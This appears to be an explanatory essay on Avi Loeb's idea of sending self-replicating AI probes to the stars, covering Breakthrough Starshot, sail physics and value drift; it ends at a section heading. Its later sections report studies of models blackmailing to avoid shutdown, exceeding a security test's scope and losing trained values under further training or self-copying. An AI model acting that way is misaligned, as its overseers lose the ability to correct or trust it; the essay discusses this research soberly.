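# Avi Loeb on sending artificial intelligence to the stars as humanity's emissary and successor

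## Loeb, Breakthrough Starshot and the origin of the proposal

Avi Loeb is a theoretical astrophysicist at Harvard University who argues that machines with artificial intelligence (AI), not people, will carry humanity's presence beyond the solar system. He envisions a small machine, perhaps a CubeSat, a standardized satellite made of cubes 10 centimetres on a side. It would carry an AI system that people had trained on Earth and a 3-D printer for replacing worn parts or making whole copies of itself. It would pursue human aims for billions of years, long after the brightening Sun has boiled off Earth's oceans and possibly long after the last human has died.

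That picture combines three claims. The first is that machines are better travellers than people, because what Loeb calls an AI astronaut, an autonomous machine with AI that explores space in place of a person, can survive where a human body cannot. The second is that machines can be humanity's emissaries, representing it elsewhere whether or not it still exists. The third is that machines will succeed us, taking over humanity's role as the bearer of intelligence or civilization. Loeb moves quickly between these claims. In *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, a Scientific American column of 2 October 2021, he wrote within a few paragraphs that AI systems could last "much longer in space than astronauts", that they could "promote our goals in the universe at large", and that they "will supersede natural intelligence".

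A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. NASA's two Voyager probes, which left Earth in 1977, are already far better interstellar travellers than any person. Their Golden Records, which carry sounds and images of life on Earth, make them modest emissaries, but nobody would call them successors. The claim that a machine travels better than a person rests on physics, engineering and medicine, while its ability to represent anyone depends on what its makers manage to put into it and how much of that is left after a million years. The claim about succession is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about what is worth preserving, and a reader who thinks AI astronauts are an excellent idea may still find the prospect of succession appalling.

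According to the author's note for his book *Interstellar*, Loeb chairs the advisory committee of Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to a nearby star. He also heads the Galileo Project, which searches for technological objects that other civilizations may have sent towards Earth. In 2026 he became leader of the UAP Science Advisory Council, which advises the US government on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the current term for UFOs. This role gives him a larger audience, but the council has no part in sending anything to the stars. Kovac (2026) reported in *The White House goes all in on aliens* that it has no budget beyond some travel expenses and no access to classified material.

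### Breakthrough Starshot

Starshot grew out of the work of another physicist, Philip Lubin of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had NASA funding to study how lasers might push a spacecraft. After a conference in 2015, Lubin sent a roadmap for interstellar flight to Pete Worden, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center. Worden passed it to Yuri Milner, a billionaire who had made his money from technology start-ups. In April 2016 Milner announced the project at the top of One World Trade Center in New York, with Loeb, Lubin, Stephen Hawking and Freeman Dyson among those on stage, and pledged $100 million toward a proof of concept. The journalist Sarah Scoles recounted this history in *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, published in Scientific American in October 2025.

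The plan was to use a huge array of lasers on the ground to propel gram-scale probes, which would pass Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, about twenty years after launch. Each probe would ride on a lightsail, a thin reflective sheet that the pressure of light accelerates. Russian rocket pioneers had proposed light propulsion in the 1920s. In the view of people who worked on Starshot, the project grew out of the realization that much smaller sails and much harder acceleration would make the whole system far cheaper.

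Worden ran the project as executive director. Its organizers listed around 30 problems to solve before launch, and 37 research groups came together to work on them. Much of the activity was meetings, and some scientists who attended never received any money. Still, researchers combined the beams of tens of lasers in the laboratory, keeping their light waves in step. Harry Atwater's team at the California Institute of Technology settled on silicon nitride as the leading sail material, and engineers pieced together wafers of it at the scale of millimetres, though the design calls for a sail several metres wide. Zachary Manchester, who had designed satellites the size of a postage stamp as a graduate student, released 105 of them into orbit in 2019 and showed that they could exchange signals. Breakthrough had helped sustain that work with small sums.

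Getting data home was harder, because a probe with the mass of a pen cap or two would have to aim a detectable signal at Earth from more than four light-years away. Kelvin Long, a physicist and aerospace engineer who joined the project early, told Scoles this was the "elephant in the room", because the early research had given it less attention than other topics.

### The dispute over what Starshot achieved

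By the time Scoles wrote her story, which ran in print as "Voyage to Nowhere", some participants no longer knew whether the project existed. Worden told her by e-mail that the programme was on hold and that Breakthrough was trying to hand parts of it to others. Lubin said of the pledge, "There was no $100 million." His group had received less than $200,000 over eight years, under 5 percent of what it spent on the subject. He calculated that Breakthrough had paid out roughly $4.5 million in total, on about 30 contracts.

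James Benford, who led Starshot's sail team for several years, replied in March 2026 on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight. He wrote that Starshot had not failed or been cancelled, and that its leaders had paused it in 2024 to reorganize and look for wider support. He described the work up to then as Phase I of several, meant only to find out whether beam-driven interstellar flight faces any "show-stoppers" and whether credible solutions exist. He argued that Phase I had achieved this purpose.

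Benford also called the $4.5 million figure absurd. He accepts the count of thirty contracts, but adds years of invitational meetings, a standing staff of advisers and about 50 papers, and puts the cost of Phase I at $25 million. The figures may differ partly because Lubin counted only the contracts, while Benford included all spending. Both are estimates by participants, and Breakthrough did not make its grants public. By either estimate, Breakthrough spent at most a quarter of Milner's pledge. Benford puts the cost of the whole research and development programme, up to and including science missions within the solar system, at $120 million, so the pledge would have paid for most of it.

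Scoles contacted both Worden and Loeb, and both declined. Benford writes that they "were not interviewed" and wrongly infers that she did not know who the main contributors were. A spokesperson for the foundation behind the project then told her a report was due around spring 2025, but it had not appeared when the magazine went to print. Benford concedes that Starshot's recent policy was to have little contact with the media, and that this left the story to its detractors. He also refers to a September 2023 summary report that Breakthrough has still not published. Neither account therefore includes Loeb's own view of how the project went.

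The two sides agree more about the engineering than their headlines suggest. Scoles, too, reports that the teams found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan in any of the four main problem areas (laser, sail, spacecraft and communications). Benford places the results at technology readiness level 2 on engineers' nine-level scale, which means the concept exists on paper but has not yet been tested by experiment. In a second article, *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026), he writes that the design needs 100 million small lasers working as one, and that its size and power are about five orders of magnitude beyond the current state of the art. Lasers would have to become a hundred to a thousand times cheaper for the full system to cost about $10 billion.

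Scoles and Benford disagree mostly about the standard by which to judge Starshot. Scoles compares it with what Milner announced in 2016, money and a path to another star, while Benford considers whether Phase I answered the question it set out to answer. Both main sources have an interest: Lubin resents that the public credits Breakthrough with a programme that NASA mostly paid for, and Benford worked under contract to Starshot. Benford's standard is fair for a first research phase, and on paper Phase I seems to have met it, though outsiders cannot fully check this while the final report remains unpublished. But it is much lower than the standard implied by the launch event. Lubin now thinks an interstellar probe is 30 to 50 years away and would require a greater effort than the Manhattan Project. Long guesses that one will launch in 30 or 40 years, whereas Milner had hoped for 20.

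### How AI entered the proposal

Neither Scoles nor Benford describes anything like Loeb's AI astronaut aboard a Starshot probe. In Benford's mission scenario, the sailcraft takes images, detects dust and particles, measures fields and sends its data to receivers on Earth. The target is 100 kilobytes, about the size of one small photograph. The probe would need some computing power, which Benford mentions alongside pointing and tracking. Participants discussed the probe as a measuring instrument and argued about how much it should and could report before it was too far away. Milner wanted video or high-resolution images, while Mason Peck, an engineer at Cornell University, thought a single yes-or-no answer would justify the mission, such as whether a planet's air contains a certain percentage of oxygen.

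Loeb's machine would also be a poor fit for Starshot's hardware. The smallest standard CubeSat weighs about a kilogram, while Starshot's designers had to account for every gram. Their probe would fly past its target without slowing down and continue into the galaxy, so it could not collect the raw material a 3-D printer needs. On this evidence, Loeb added the AI himself, in magazine columns written outside the project.

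Loeb developed the proposal in stages across his columns. Loeb (2017) observed that human bodies all go back to the Earth, with the one exception of Clyde Tombaugh, the discoverer of Pluto, some of whose ashes are travelling on NASA's New Horizons spacecraft. He would return to this image later, but at that point he used it to show how brief and local a human life is. In January 2019, in *Our Future in Space Will Echo Our Future on Earth*, he imagined interstellar craft carrying robots and 3-D printers, and microbes as "tiny astronauts" that could start colonies of life elsewhere. He mentioned AI in that column only as a force in the labour market on Earth.

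Loeb added AI to a spacecraft proposal in November 2020, when *Noah's Spaceship* described a CubeSat carrying an AI system and a printer. The AI would serve as an archive, storing the DNA of every species on Earth so that the printer could make "the seeds of life" on demand. The craft would stay in the solar system and adjust its distance from the Sun as the Sun swelled. In July 2021 Loeb wrote about a meeting between human and alien AI systems, and hoped that ours would outsmart theirs.

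On 12 September 2021, Loeb published *Looking for Interstellar Monuments*. It discusses Tombaugh's ashes again, this time as a failed monument, because burnt DNA holds no useful information. Loeb again proposes a CubeSat with AI and a printer as the alternative, but now the AI is the purpose of the voyage. He suggests that each of us could train an AI system on our own sense of meaning and purpose and send it to the stars as a "technological avatar" that reflects our aims and outlook. Less than a year earlier, he had proposed using AI to store life's blueprints near the Sun. Loeb does not mention Starshot in this column, the October 2021 column or the two earlier ones from 2019 and 2020, although Starshot was still holding technical meetings in 2021 and 2022.

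He does mention the Galileo Project, which he had recently announced, in both 2021 columns. He reasons that if humanity will one day send out AI CubeSats, a civilization that arose around an older star may already have done so, and astronomers could look for them near Earth. So from its first full statement, the proposal described what humanity might send and also gave a reason to expect that another civilization had already sent something similar.

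Several related essays followed. Loeb's dated list, *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb*, includes "Will Autonomous AI Systems Replace Astronauts?" on 17 September 2021, "A.I. Astronauts from Advanced Civilizations" on 11 October and "Our Avatars in Space" on 25 October. "Two Choices in Space Exploration" appeared in the Washington newspaper The Hill on 27 January 2022. Later essays are more scattered. "Artificial Intelligence in Space", "Who Will Represent Humanity in Interstellar Space?" and "Employing AI for Space Exploration" appeared between June and October 2024, and "Life As-We-Do-Not-Know-It: AI and Alien Intelligence" in February 2026.

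The core idea has changed little in that time. In the Museum of Science's short video *Can AI Find Life Beyond Earth?* (December 2024), Loeb described AI that could withstand long journeys and print things we care about from the raw materials of other planets, much as a dandelion sends its seeds out on the wind. He leaves people out of it because humans, he said in remarks that Nieman Reports published, "are not suited for space".

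## Why machines would travel instead of people

Loeb's first argument for sending machines is the length of the journey. In remarks for a documentary that Fox News reported in 2023, he said that chemical rockets would need 50,000 years to reach even the nearest star, and that AI systems "have that patience" and can lie dormant on the way. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light-years away, or about 40 trillion kilometres. A craft moving at 25 kilometres per second would take roughly 50,800 years to get there, which supports Loeb's figure. Voyager 1 is slower, at about 17 kilometres per second. In November 2026, 49 years after launch, it reached one light-day from Earth, as Gohd (2026) reported in *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*. Proxima Centauri is about 1,550 times as far away.

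Chemical rockets are slow because they have to accelerate their own fuel, as Loeb explains in *"Technological Selection" in the Race to Interstellar Space*, a column for The Debrief. The ratio of a rocket's fuelled mass to its final mass is e^(v/u), where v is the speed it gains and u is the speed of its exhaust. The best chemical engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. A rocket must therefore start out 260 times as heavy as it ends up to reach 25 kilometres per second, and 67,000 times as heavy to reach 50.

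Loeb does not always respect this limit. In January 2023, in The Debrief's *Imagine Interstellar*, he imagined using methane and oxygen to launch one-kilogram probes to 200 million stars a year, and calculated that at 100 kilometres per second they would reach Proxima in about 10,000 years. But he budgets only a few percent of Earth's natural methane output, or about 15 kilograms per probe. Even with enough oxygen to burn that methane, and with weightless tanks and engines, a one-kilogram probe would reach only about 16 kilometres per second, slightly less than Voyager's speed.

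*Health risks of space tourism*, a 2021 column in The Hill by Loeb and Merav Opher, an astronomer at Boston University, describes the danger that radiation poses to the human body in space. Solar flares throw out energetic particles for minutes or hours, and the strongest can kill an astronaut outside Earth's magnetic field. Galactic cosmic rays are constant, and Opher and Loeb write that they would become life-threatening on a journey of more than three years. They call it a "safe bet" to send robots for now, or eventually AI astronauts, because hardware can be made far more resistant to such particles than the human body.

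Opher and Loeb were writing about Mars, and they give no dose or risk figure for the three-year limit. An article in The Space Review lists the effects of deep-space radiation among the remaining blind spots of space medicine. Much of the direct experience comes from the 24 Apollo astronauts who flew to the Moon, on trips of less than two weeks. The exact limit hardly matters for a journey to a star, because even Starshot's 21 years would be seven times as long. Nearly all of that time would pass outside the heliosphere, the bubble of solar wind that blocks about three quarters of galactic cosmic rays. Thick shielding would help, but it is heavy.

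### Why mass decides the matter

A faster ship would shorten the journey, but its energy rises steeply with speed and in direct proportion to mass. The kinetic energy of a moving body is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 20 percent of light speed γ is 1.0206, which gives:

- for one gram, 1.9 trillion joules, the energy of about 440 tonnes of TNT;
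- for one kilogram, 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joules, the energy of a large hydrogen bomb;
- for 100 tonnes, 1.9 × 10²⁰ joules, nearly a third of the energy humanity uses in a year.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) uses an estimate that carrying one person between the stars would take a mass of roughly 100 tonnes. Engineers can shrink a camera and a transmitter to about a gram, but they cannot do much to reduce the size of a passenger or the air, food and shielding the passenger needs.

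### How a laser pushes a sail

A lightsail avoids the rocket's problem by leaving its energy source behind. In *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, Parkin (2018), who was Starshot's systems director, looked for the cheapest combination of lasers, optics and energy storage that would bring one gram of payload to 20 percent of light speed. The resulting craft has a sail 4.1 metres wide and weighs 3.6 grams in total.

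The flight begins when a mothership releases the sail, 60,000 kilometres from the laser in Parkin's model. On the ground, a vast number of small lasers fire together. The atmosphere would distort their light, so in the scheme Benford describes, the array monitors a beacon satellite and adjusts each laser's light until all the waves reach the sail in phase.

Light carries momentum even though it has no mass. A photon transfers its momentum to the sail when it is absorbed, and almost twice as much when it bounces straight back. The force on the sail is F = (P/c)(2R + A), where P is the arriving power measured on board, c is the speed of light, R is the fraction the sail reflects and A is the fraction it absorbs. Because c is so large, even an enormous power gives a weak push. In Parkin's design, 8.7 gigawatts on every square metre produce a pressure of 40 pascals, equivalent to a moderate breeze,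 but this is enough to accelerate a 3.6-gram craft at 14,900 times Earth's gravity.

Heat is the main constraint at first. Parkin assumes that the sail absorbs only one part in 100 million of the light, but for the first three minutes the laser still has to run below full power to keep the sail under 625 kelvin. Later the sail is so far away that most of the beam misses it, and by the end less than a fifth of the light reaches it. The sail reaches full speed after nine minutes.

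Nobody can steer the craft during that time, because the round trip for light between laser and sail grows from 0.4 seconds to 134 seconds, so the sail has to keep itself centred on the beam. A conical sail can do this because the light pushes it back when it drifts sideways. Experiments with cones five centimetres wide in a microwave beam have confirmed this. A flat sail could do the same with fine gratings that scatter the light at an angle. After the push, the craft can turn edge-on so less gas and dust hits it.

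At full speed, the probe carries 6.7 trillion joules of kinetic energy, and the laser system uses 34 times as much energy to accelerate it. The electricity costs only about $6 million per launch, but sending 100 tonnes at the same speed and efficiency would take about a decade of the world's energy use.

People could in principle travel this way too. *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails* (Parkin 2022) describes a 100,000-tonne vessel, 74 kilometres across, that would accelerate at a comfortable one Earth gravity for 21 days, reach 7 percent of light speed and arrive in about 60 years. Its laser would need a peak power of 380 petawatts, twice the power of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Parkin thinks space solar power or fusion might supply this within a few centuries. Because of the expense, people would travel long after machines.

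### From a Starshot probe to an emissary

The same arithmetic that makes interstellar travel impractical for people also makes most of what Loeb wants his machines to do impractical. A Starshot probe would cover the distance from Earth to the Sun in about 42 minutes and has no way to slow down. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design that relies on a swarm of such probes. According to the account on Centauri Dreams, the team would launch 1,000 and expects about 300 to remain on arrival. Their close pass of the planet Proxima b would last less than a minute. Software on board would then choose what to send home from possibly billions of images per probe. This software is a kind of AI, but its job is to sort images, and the probes could not land.

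A heavier machine has to go more slowly, but Benford cites a rule for such systems by which speed falls only with the fourth root of mass. If the rule holds over so wide a range of masses, the laser that sends 3.6 grams at 20 percent of light speed could send a one-kilogram craft, sail included, at about 5 percent, reaching Proxima in under 90 years. Parkin's 2022 paper includes a cheaper option for travel within the solar system, a 10-kilogram CubeSat that a $610 million laser pushes to 0.1 percent of light speed. At that speed, it would take more than 4,000 years to reach Proxima.

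| Craft | Speed | Time to Proxima | Time to cross the Earth–Sun distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 17 km/s | 75,000 years | 102 days |
| Loeb's chemical rocket | 25 km/s | 50,800 years | 69 days |
| Loeb's kilogram probe | 100 km/s | 12,700 years | 17 days |
| 10 kg CubeSat on a sail | 300 km/s | 4,240 years | 6 days |
| 100,000-tonne crewed sail | 7% of light speed | 61 years | 2 hours |
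| Starshot probe | 20% of light speed | 21 years | 42 minutes |

The slow craft at the top of the table would have weeks to make observations, and braking from 25 kilometres per second is at least conceivable. But they would have to arrive in working order. Solar panels are useless between the stars, so spacecraft that go far from the Sun carry plutonium-238, whose heat output halves every 88 years. It could power a 90-year flight, but after 1,000 years it would give less than a two-thousandth of its original heat, and after about 7,000 years a kilogram would be down to its last atom. Voyager 1 runs on this fuel, and NASA expects it to keep working until at least 2027 (Howell, 2026, *What's next for NASA interstellar Voyager 1 probe after passing 1 light-day*). Its team was dealing with a new communications fault while celebrating the light-day milestone (Gohd, 2026, *Voyager 1 team, unbowed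 by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone*). A fast sail might also draw power from interstellar gas, which Parkin calculates would strike it with 0.7 kilowatts if it flew face-on. That power falls with the cube of speed, so a slow craft would get practically nothing.

Loeb proposes keeping the machine dormant during the journey. Hein and Baxter independently proposed the same for their AI, with starlight powering it back on. This deals with the power supply, but cosmic rays damage circuits whether or not they are switched on. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's engineers tested the company's AI chips for use in orbit and found no permanent failures at a radiation dose equal to that of a five-year mission. The chips might well survive more, but a 50,000-year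 journey is ten thousand times as long. Loeb would have the machine print its own spare parts, but it can hardly do that while dormant.

### When an AI becomes lighter than a person

Hein, an aerospace engineer, and Baxter, a science-fiction writer, also estimated when a machine with human-level intelligence would be a lighter payload than a human passenger. They assumed that it would need as much computing as a simulation of a human brain, which they put at 10²⁰ operations per second. They took the computing power per kilogram of an existing supercomputer and assumed a 100,000-fold improvement by 2050. The result is a 40-tonne computer that draws about 100 megawatts. Solar cells add 100 tonnes, radiators to get rid of the heat add another 100, and other systems bring the total to 260. As computers improve, this payload shrinks. It falls below the 100 tonnes they allowed for a human between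 2050 and 2060, and by 2090 it could weigh about a kilogram.

These dates depend on guesses about computing that could be off by many orders of magnitude. Hein and Baxter estimate that such an AI might need anywhere from 10 watts to 100 gigawatts of power. They also acknowledge that a crew would consist of many people, so comparing the machine with one passenger understates what sending humans would require.

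The assumption that has aged worst is that the AI would have to simulate a brain. The leading AI systems of 2026 don't, yet they write software and prove mathematical theorems at an expert level. Training them takes whole data centres, but those can stay on Earth. A running copy probably needs a rack or so of chips and something like 100 kilowatts, a thousandth of what Hein and Baxter assumed. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a satellite of about 150 tonnes with 16 megawatts for computing, or 112.5 kilowatts per tonne. That is under a third of the ratio Hein and Baxter expected by the 2050s. At that ratio, 100 kilowatts would still require only about a tonne of spacecraft, so on mass alone the break-even point may already have passed.

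That would not make an AI astronaut ready to launch. The orbital design relies on sunlight near Earth, and no AI system has yet run a spacecraft for decades without help. A tonne is also nearly 300,000 times the mass of a Starshot probe. An AI system could be lighter than a human and still be far too heavy for the available laser, which can push only a few grams.

### Technological selection

Loeb thinks the slowness of today's craft matters less than it seems, because later spacecraft will overtake earlier ones. He calls this "technological selection", and thought of it when he noticed faster boats passing his ferry from Cape Cod. Suppose a probe leaves for Proxima in 2030 at 100 kilometres per second and a lightsail follows a century later at 20 percent of light speed. The sail passes the probe after two months and arrives in 2151, when the probe still has about 12,600 years to go. Anyone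 living there would meet our newer technology first. Loeb adds that later craft are also more likely to be still working when they arrive.

The arithmetic of overtaking is sound, but the comparison with Darwin is loose. Natural selection needs things that reproduce and pass on their traits, and a faster boat is not descended from the ferry it overtakes. Loeb comes closer to Darwin's idea in Live Science's *How to tell if extraterrestrial visitors are friend or foe*, where he says that selection would favour alien systems that last, multiply quickly, spread at high speed and repair themselves. Machines that copy themselves could evolve in something like the biological sense.

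The argument also fits poorly with Loeb's own proposal. A given laser pushes the lightest craft fastest, so the first human object to reach another star would probably be a bare sail with a camera, and the AI emissary would arrive later. And if later craft always arrive first, there is little reason to launch now. Hein and Baxter call this the "waiting paradox". Each year of progress in computing makes the payload lighter and the mission cheaper, so its builders can always justify another delay. Loeb accepts that early attempts matter less than later ones. The best reason to launch early anyway is that the later ones might never happen, and he does warn that a civilization may destroy itself before it reaches interstellar space.

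### Robots or crews

The choice between machines and people is much more contested inside the solar system. In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), the science writer Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal at the time, argue that robots should do almost all exploration beyond Earth orbit. According to *More machine than human?* (Beichman, 2023), a review by an astronomer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Goldsmith and Rees estimate that human missions cost about 50 times as much as robotic ones. They expect better AI to widen the gap, and they worry that astronauts would contaminate Mars before anyone knows whether it ever had life.

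A more hostile review of *The End of Astronauts*, published in The Space Review in 2022, concentrates on AI. Goldsmith and Rees cite a 2012 comparison by the planetary scientist Ian Crawford, who judged humans superior in 13 of 18 exploration skills. They predict that within 20 to 30 years people will keep their lead in only a couple of these, and the reviewer complains that they offer no support for this. The reviewer also said that general-purpose AI had lagged behind predictions for decades, but recent progress has made that point largely out of date. Planetary missions still take many years to develop, so new AI reaches other planets late.

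Supporters of crewed missions reply that cost per mission is the wrong measure because astronauts get more done. *Why send people back to the Moon?* (Stahl, 2025), written for the Planetary Society, cites experts who say that astronauts are up to 100 times as expensive as rovers but up to 1,000 times as efficient. Both numbers are upper limits, so their ratio is weak evidence that crews are better value. Still, the Apollo 17 crew drove about 35 kilometres on the Moon in three days, a distance that took the Opportunity rover more than eight years on Mars. Steve Squyres, who led the science on that rover, has said that an astronaut could finish its day's work in under a minute.

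Much of that advantage comes from having someone on the spot who can decide what to do next, while a rover depends on experts on Earth. An AI astronaut is meant to make such decisions itself, so the best argument for crews also supports sending Loeb's kind of robot, provided it is dexterous enough to carry them out. Stahl sees no point in sending astronauts on a one-way flight past Pluto, let alone to another star.

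But governments do not send people into space mainly for science. Beichman expects politics and "more visceral, human desires" to put astronauts back on the Moon regardless of how the costs compare, and Giovanni Zanalda, in Duke Today's *Artemis II Mission to the Moon* (2026), says NASA's current programme aims for a sustained human presence there. Hein and Baxter similarly say that a human crew would travel to the stars to settle. A machine can do a scientist's work more cheaply, but it cannot replace a settler if the purpose of the voyage is for people to live somewhere else.

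## What the machines would carry and do

With no people aboard, Loeb's CubeSat has to carry human goals in software. In *Looking for Interstellar Monuments*, his Scientific American column of September 2021, he wrote that it would take "the torch of our goals" into the Milky Way. He thinks of it as a monument, like a cave painting, a statue or a piece of music. He considers ideas the best monuments, since they last as long as some brain knows about them. Because the Sun will eventually destroy every brain on Earth, he wants to keep an artificial one somewhere safer.

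### The emissary's working life

The machine would first be trained on Earth, which Loeb compares to educating children at home and at school before sending them out into the world. In an e-mail to The Daily Galaxy that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he said the training should include "our preferred set of values, goals and guiding principles", so that the machine can learn from experience. After launch and a long dormant journey, it would print replacements for its damaged parts. On a planet with suitable raw material, it would print copies of itself or other things that people on Earth care about. Loeb compared this stage to a dandelion sending out seeds in his Museum of Science video.

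Unlike a CubeSat, a dandelion seed contains everything it needs to build a whole plant out of air, water and soil. A 3-D printer shapes material that somebody has already refined, and it can make a bracket or an antenna but not the processor that runs the AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Humans May Be 'Autonomous Probes' Created by Aliens, Avi Loeb Claims*, Loeb noted in a 2026 essay, while making a different point, that chips start out as quartz-rich sand, which industry turns into ultra-pure silicon by intensive heating and chemical processing. A self-copying probe would have to bring a chip factory or a stock of finished chips. If half the mass of a one-kilogram probe consisted of spare computers weighing 10 grams each, it could make 50 copies, but those copies would have no spare computers with which to make more.

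Other designers plan for a much bigger craft. The Initiative for Interstellar Studies' *von Neumann AI Probe* project, which produced Hein and Baxter's estimates of many tonnes, would put its craft into orbit close to the star, where it can generate the most power for computing. The craft would then prepare for further exploration. A machine of that size might at least have room for mining and refining equipment.

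### Adaptation or duplication

In The Debrief's *AI: Intelligent Adaptation, or Barbarian Duplication?*, Loeb offers two choices for what the machines should make. Under choice A, AI astronauts plant "seeds of scientific innovation" elsewhere and develop new systems to suit each place. Under choice B, humanity makes many copies of what nature has already produced on Earth. Loeb favours A and says B stands for barbarian.

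His main reason is that Earth's organisms are adapted to Earth. Other planets could be too extreme for terrestrial life to survive, while an AI system could learn from unfamiliar terrain and try out new designs with its printer. He expects such machines to cope better with asteroid impacts, nearby supernovas or the loss of a planet's atmosphere. He notes that the dinosaurs were not smart enough to build telescopes that would have warned them. He grants that B has one strength, since simple copies could spread to many places at once, like the Omicron variant of the coronavirus.

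Loeb also thinks that people are drawn to B because they like themselves. They imagine that natural selection in another Earth-like place would again produce something special, though he sees no guarantee of that. But this is an objection to rerunning evolution, whereas B as he defines it copies organisms that already exist. His historical example is weak too. He notes that the ideas of Greek philosophy outlived the Roman Empire despite Rome's military might. Those ideas survived because scribes kept copying the texts, and many of the scribes worked in the eastern half of that same empire.

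Choice A also requires copying, since a single machine, however well it adapts, leaves no successor when it breaks down. The choices differ mainly in whether the copies may change. Loeb calls A a "supervised evolution", but AI systems would do the supervising, and they would judge what counts as an improvement by whatever values they had at the time. Much therefore depends on how well their makers can instil values and whether those values last.

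### Machines as children

In the same Debrief column, Loeb calls AI systems "our technological kids". The comparison makes the task sound more familiar than it is, because children feel pain and become attached to their caregivers without being taught. A parent who explains that hitting hurts can appeal to something the child already knows. A language model has no such body or infancy, so its developers have to instill concern for others through text and rewards.

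Upbringing also involves years of correction. Parents see what a child does and can respond within seconds, and later teachers, friends, employers and courts take over. A probe at Proxima, 4.24 light-years away, would wait about 8.5 years for Earth to answer a question, so only two exchanges would fit into an 18-year childhood.

AI developers have some advantages over parents. They can run thousands of copies through the same simulated crisis, look for warning signs in the network's internal activity, and start again if they dislike the result. Parents generally accept that their children will develop their own values. Loeb could accept the same of his machines and still be proud of them, but then he could not count on them to carry our goals.

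### How reliably training instils values

Current AI systems mostly behave well in ordinary use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, a researcher who posts as evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier finding that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Later researchers cite it as evidence that good behaviour carries over better to new situations if developers teach a model the values behind the behaviour as well as examples of it.

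An emissary most needs values that hold when experience rewards the opposite. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They first trained it on a "constitution" of five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way. Halfway through this second training, the model gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, against 82 percent for a version that had never learned the constitution. By the end, the two rates were about equal. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models reasoned in writing that the rules did not cover the case, compared with 34 percent for the other version. Reminders of the constitution did not restore the refusals.

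The constitution-trained models did still cheat less on one set of tasks, which differed from those in the later training. Larger models might also keep their values better. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the existing evidence mixed on whether values that developers teach early survive later training. But the later training in these experiments is short, while a machine sent to the stars would go on learning for millions of years with no one to restore its original rules.

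The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that developers can safely train and observe an AI only where it has no real chance of going rogue, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to situations where it does. A probe light-years from anyone who could switch it off would always be in such a situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that even under supervision, a recent Claude model went beyond the permitted scope of a security test in nine of 43 runs.

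Developers also struggle to show that training has worked. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the report's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

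We could not count on an AI astronaut being too limited to do harm, because it would have to repair itself, find raw materials, build things and make every decision alone. The usual checks would not help much after launch either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. All of them depend on people seeing the results in time to intervene.

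### What adaptation does to the values

A machine that never changes could keep its goals for a very long time. Software can copy a file exactly, compare the copy with the original and repair any differences, as long as enough intact copies remain. Choice A rules this out because it requires the machine to learn. Ideally the machine would improve its methods and leave its goals alone, but today's AI systems store both in the same network, where changes to one part can affect others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), a large study of this entanglement, measures how training a model to follow one value affects how well it follows values it was not trained on.

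In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six language models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions in 54 experiments. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing, even in a run of 101 rounds, although the wording changed. This is mildly good news for Loeb, but Stroganov measured the content of the instructions, not how the models behaved. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave programming agents different starting values, such as openness or conservation. When the agents could revise these values, the range of their average scores shrank to a third of what it was with fixed values, so the starting values mattered less, at least on that task.

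The problem grows each time the machines copy themselves. Neighbouring stars are roughly five light-years apart, so a line of machines that reproduced at every stop would go through about 20,000 generations crossing the galaxy. If one copy in 1,000 had altered values and nothing corrected the change, about two lines in a billion would arrive with the original values. If the error rate were one in 10,000, about 14 percent would.

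Some changes would also spread more than others. The first machine might have instructions to make only a few copies and then stop. A descendant that lost this limit, through a fault or through learning, would leave more descendants than its relatives, and after enough generations most of the machines would come from that line. Loeb has argued that selection among alien machines would favour the ones that multiply quickly, and the same would apply to ours.

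### Does an avatar preserve a person?

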